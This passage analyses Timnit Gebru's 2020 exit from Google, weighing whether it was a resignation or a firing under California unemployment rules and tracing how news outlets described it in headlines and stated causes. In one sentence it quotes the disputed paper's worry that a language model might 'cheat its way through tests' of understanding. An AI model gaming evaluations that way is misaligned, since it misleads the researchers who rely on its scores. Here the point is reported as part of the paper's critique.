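Kacholia's "effective today" resembles the first case if Google stopped Gebru's pay that day, and the second if it paid her through a reasonable transition. Gebru had not announced a departure date, so her loss is harder to calculate. But she meant to stay beyond 2 December, so stopping her pay then would have cost her money. The human resources company TriNet notes that some other states have a similar rule.

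**Could she have taken it back?** An employer doesn't have to let a worker withdraw a clear resignation. In EDD's main example, the worker changed her mind two weeks after giving notice, when her employer had already interviewed several applicants and was about to choose one. Google ended Gebru's job about a day after receiving her email, and that same night she publicly denied having resigned, so Google could hardly have argued that it had already done much to replace her.

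California also recognises a "constructive quit", in which a worker knowingly does something that leaves the employer no reasonable alternative to firing them. One example is a truck driver who lost his licence for drunk driving. The list email would fit this definition poorly, because Kacholia could have reprimanded Gebru or waited for her to return from vacation.

**Did both sides misunderstand?** In one case before the board, a worker and his boss each reasonably thought the other had ended the job. The board treated this as neither a quit nor a discharge, and the worker could still get benefits. Google could say Kacholia honestly took the conditions email for a resignation. That might explain why she accepted it, but it would not explain the date she chose, because she wrote that she knew Gebru had a later one in mind.

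On the public facts, an EDD official would probably have classified Gebru's departure as a discharge, unless Google had paid her for a transition period. The official would then have had to consider whether the list email was misconduct, a word Kacholia did not use in her reply. The law presumes that it was not unless the employer gives written notice otherwise. The decision would have settled Gebru's right to benefits, but not whether Google had broken the law or whether newspapers should write "resigned" or "fired".

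### Rulings and missing evidence

No court or agency is known to have ruled on Gebru's departure. Simonite's June 2021 account mentions no lawsuit by her against Google over it, though that does not rule out a private settlement or a benefits claim. On the day Gebru lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally dismissing workers, but Kahn's report shows that the complaint concerned people who had helped to organise earlier protests.

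The most important missing document is the email in which Gebru set out her conditions. Kacholia and Mitchell both received it, so Google presumably still has copies. Kacholia's full message telling the Ethical AI team that Gebru had resigned would also be useful, as would the unpublished findings of Google's internal review.

Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, may soon add evidence. Simon & Schuster lists it for US publication on 16 February 2027. The publisher's promotional description gives her side of the dispute, saying that she "was fired for raising the alarm about bias". The 288-page book starts with her childhood, so the events of December 2020 may take up only a small part. Her memory of what she meant, six years later, would be weaker evidence than the email itself. If she kept a copy of the email and prints it, readers will be able to check Dean's paraphrase against it for the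 first time.

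## How the press described the departure

No reporter who covered the departure in its first week seems to have had the conditions email. On the night of 2 December, reporters had only Gebru's tweets. Within about two days they also had interviews with her, two leaked emails and drafts of the disputed paper, so stories published hours apart relied on quite different evidence.

### Wednesday night to Thursday evening

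Bloomberg based its first story on the tweets alone. It described the contents of the list email as "unknown" and said Gebru had hinted at a disagreement over a research paper without giving details. Google's representatives in California did not reply that night, and those in Paris and Brussels had no immediate comment the next morning. The story did report that Gebru had said she would resign if Google could not meet her demands, so this was public before Google had commented.

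Business Insider also worked from the tweets. *Black Lives Apparently Don't Matter* (alphabetworkers, 2020), from a newsletter for Google's worker movement, reprinted parts of the Business Insider story and accused Google of making "false claims about what happened". The newsletter's editor, former Google employee Bruce Hahne, acknowledged that the key email was not yet public. He relied instead on what he saw as a pattern of Google firing people from minority groups who spoke out.

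Platformer, the newsletter of the technology journalist Casey Newton, published the leaked emails on Thursday 3 December. VentureBeat updated its first report that day with the list email at 11:29 a.m. and Dean's staff email at 1:45 p.m., presumably Pacific time, which shows roughly when they appeared. Google did not immediately respond to Platformer, but it soon answered other outlets by pointing to the leak, sending VentureBeat a link to the Platformer article and referring Fortune's AI editor, Kahn, to Dean's email. Kahn's story is timed at 11:11 a.m. Pacific and notes that he later added Dean's email and comments Gebru had made to Bloomberg, so his first version probably relied on the tweets too.

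Those comments came from an interview on Thursday. Google did not reply to several requests for comment. By 8:56 p.m. in California, the story was in its fourth version, titled *Google’s Co-Head of Ethical AI Says She Was Fired by Email* (Bloomberg Law, 2020). The original headline had "for Email" instead of "by Email", which made an email the reason for the firing. The new headline described how Gebru was told, although the opening paragraph still gave the list email as the reason.

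In *Google Ousts Top AI Ethicist*, written for the website Futurism, Robitzki summarised the affair using the two leaked emails and a report by OneZero, which had spoken to Gebru. He still found the paper's precise topic unclear.

For the New York Times story *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.*, Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) interviewed Gebru and read both the list email and the paper, which gave them more information than most outlets had that day. A Google spokesman declined to comment, so they quoted Dean's message to staff.

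Metz and Wakabayashi seem to have merged Gebru's two emails of 1 December. They describe one email, to a group that included Google employees, and later write that "in the email sent Tuesday evening" she said she would resign after an appropriate time unless Google explained itself. The email to the group contains no such statement, as VentureBeat pointed out on the same day. Someone who read only the Times could think that Gebru had announced her conditions to a mailing list.

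Reuters had seen Dean's email and a draft of the paper but took Gebru's side from Twitter, in a report the Oman Observer published as *Top AI researcher says Google fired her; company denies it* (2020). NPR (2020) interviewed Gebru and obtained Dean's email. Its story was mainly about the employees' petition, to which Google had no immediate response. NPR disclosed that Google is one of its financial supporters. In NPR's account, Gebru threatened to resign and then wrote to the mailing list. Simonite gave the same order of events six months later.

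### The first accounts of the paper

Reuters and the Times each gave the paper only a few sentences. According to Reuters, the paper argued that technology companies could do more to stop systems that mimic human writing from worsening gender bias and offensive language. The Times reported that one of the systems the paper criticised underpins Google's search engine.

VentureBeat published a much fuller account, based on a draft of the paper, by early Friday at the latest. It quoted the authors' worry that a model might "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding", in which case researchers would learn little from a high score about how to build a machine that understands. It also covered their recommendations, such as working with the people a system affects and judging models by measures like energy efficiency instead of benchmark scores. The story at first named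 Emily Denton as a co-author instead of Emily Bender, and VentureBeat corrected the error on Friday morning.

Bender gave MIT Technology Review a copy of the paper for its story that Friday. She asked the magazine not to publish it, because it was an early draft, and not to name her Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions. VentureBeat had apparently named them already. The magazine wrote that Gebru and Google had declined to comment beyond their social media posts, although Gebru had spoken to Bloomberg, NPR and the Times the day before.

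The magazine had a copy of the draft and checked Dean's complaint that the paper ignored relevant research. It found that the draft mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, but argued that these had not been enough. Dean's complaint was therefore overstated if he meant that the paper left out this research entirely. He could still object that it missed the latest work, and Bender said she was open to adding references.

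The Associated Press also saw the paper. Its report, which NDTV (2020) carried, quotes the statement Dean made on Friday. That statement gave reporters an on-the-record comment instead of a leaked email.

By 9 December, the press was asking why the paper would have bothered Google. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, pointed to the company's commercial interest in language models. Google used its language model BERT in search and had optimised it for chips that only its cloud customers could rent. One forecast put the market for language software at $22.3 billion a year by 2025.

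Kahn also reported facts that weaken this theory. Other researchers had already made many of the same criticisms, and OpenAI had discussed bias and environmental harm in its own paper on GPT-3, its only commercial product at the time. Kahn suggested that large corporations may simply dislike paying people to criticise their technology. Google again declined to comment and pointed him to Dean's email, so he had proposed a plausible motive but had no evidence from inside the company that anyone had acted on it.

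A day later, Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) recounted the week's events, drawing mostly on tweets, leaked emails and other outlets' reports.

### Headlines and opening lines

The outlets used these words for the end of Gebru's job:

| Report | Headline | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 3 December | "Says She Was Fired" | "said she was fired" |
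| Metz and Wakabayashi, New York Times, 3 December | "Says She Was Fired" | "said she was fired" |
| Oman Observer, Reuters text, 4 December | "says Google fired her; company denies it" | "says she was fired" |
| Platformer, 3 December | "got an ethical AI researcher fired" | "Gebru was fired" |
| NPR, 3 December | "Ouster" | "the firing of a colleague" |
| Kahn, Fortune, 3 December | "departure" | "has left Google, saying she was fired" |
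| Kahn, Fortune, 4 December | "firing" | "says she was fired" |
| MIT Technology Review, 4 December | "forced Timnit Gebru out" | "announced via Twitter that the company had forced her out" |
| Kahn, Fortune, 9 December | "ouster" | "recent departure" |
| Columbia Journalism Review, 10 December | "fires" | "she says she was effectively fired" |

Bloomberg, the Times and Reuters attributed the claim that Gebru was fired to Gebru herself, in both the headline and the text. The Wall Street Journal did the same in its headline, but also called her email "impolitic". Google News lists that headline under Rob Copeland's byline. Of these outlets, only Reuters put Google's denial in the headline.

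Platformer and The Verge both stated as fact that Google had fired Gebru. The Verge's headline was "Google fires prominent AI ethicist Timnit Gebru". Platformer's choice is odder, because its article also included Dean's claim that she had resigned.

Several outlets were less consistent. Fortune's 4 December story, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020), stated the firing as fact in the headline but as Gebru's claim in the first paragraph. Columbia Journalism Review did the same. NPR did the reverse, attributing the word "ouster" to Google employees in its headline and then mentioning "the firing" without attribution in its first sentence.

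The headlines on the Bloomberg interview varied more than its text. The Los Angeles Times ran it with a headline saying that Gebru "says she was fired after challenging company on diversity". BusinessLIVE, in South Africa, ran much the same text under the headline "Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper", which gives a different cause and doesn't attribute the claim to Gebru.

Words such as "departure" and "exit" fit either account. "Ouster", "forced out" and the Associated Press's "pushed out" are vaguer than "fired" but not neutral, because they rule out Google's claim that Gebru chose to leave. None of these outlets stated as fact that she had resigned. Reporting that Gebru said she was fired was the most careful choice that week, since Google disputed her account and reporters could not read the email at issue.

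Some outlets later described the departure more firmly as forced. MIT Technology Review's coverage on 4 December opened with what Gebru "announced". *I started crying* (2020), which it published on 16 December, opens by saying that Google "forced out" its ethical AI co-lead. The Times had made the same change by March 2021, when it published *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (Metz, 2021) under a summary saying that Google "forced out two well-known artificial intelligence experts". The second was presumably Mitchell, so the summary uses the same phrase for both departures, although Google openly said it had fired Mitchell and did not say that about Gebru.

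By then reporters had Gebru's longer interviews, her team's letters and Google's announcement that it would change how it handled some employees' departures. They still did not have the email in which Gebru set out her conditions for staying, or the findings of Google's review. The firmer wording is a reasonable judgement based on what was public, but no new document had settled whether she resigned or was fired.

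### How the stated cause changed

Gebru's first tweet blamed her email to a mailing list. That same night she also tweeted to Dean, "I realize how much large language models are worth to you now," which Kahn quoted the next day. She was therefore connecting her treatment with her research from the start, though she named the email as the immediate cause. A week later she still wrote of "my email that got me 'resignated'", in a tweet that Columbia Journalism Review quotes.

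Press reports began mentioning the research paper on Thursday, and initially gave several causes at once. The Times said in its headline that Gebru was fired over a paper, and in its first paragraph that she was fired after criticising Google's minority hiring and the biases in AI. Its second paragraph reported her tweet about the email. NPR cited both the paper and the email, and quoted Ifeoma Ozoma, a friend of Gebru's who had worked at Google, saying that Gebru was fired "because of who she is and not because of what she did". On Friday the Associated Press led with the paper, writing that Google had pushed Gebru out in a dispute over it, and mentioned the list email further down.

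The earlier emphasis continued into 2021. When Google fired Mitchell that February, Fortune (2021) wrote that Gebru said Google had fired her after she raised questions about its treatment of Black employees.

By 2026, accounts of Gebru's departure often gave the paper as the only reason. In August the US news programme Democracy Now! introduced her as someone Google fired "for writing a paper" about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. On her profile on the social network Mastodon, Gebru gives two reasons: her writing about the dangers of such models, and "raising awareness about workplace discrimination". In its description of her memoir, her publisher says she was fired for raising the alarm about bias, which could refer to either. Language models are far better known now than they were in 2020, which probably helps explain why the paper comes first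 in short introductions of her.

Each of these versions leaves out something important. A version that mentions only the list email leaves out the dispute over the paper, which had led Gebru to offer to leave.

Explaining the departure by the paper alone leaves out both emails of 1 December. Nobody is known to have threatened Gebru's job for writing the paper, and Mitchell, a co-author, kept hers for more than two months after Gebru's departure. Google may still have wanted Gebru gone because of the paper, but Democracy Now! presented this as fact, and its introduction mentions neither her conditions nor Google's claim that she resigned.

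Gebru's profile comes closer to what happened, because her complaint about discrimination was a large part of her email to an internal list. It also omits the conditions she set for staying, but it links to Simonite's WIRED article, which reports them along with Google's position that she resigned.
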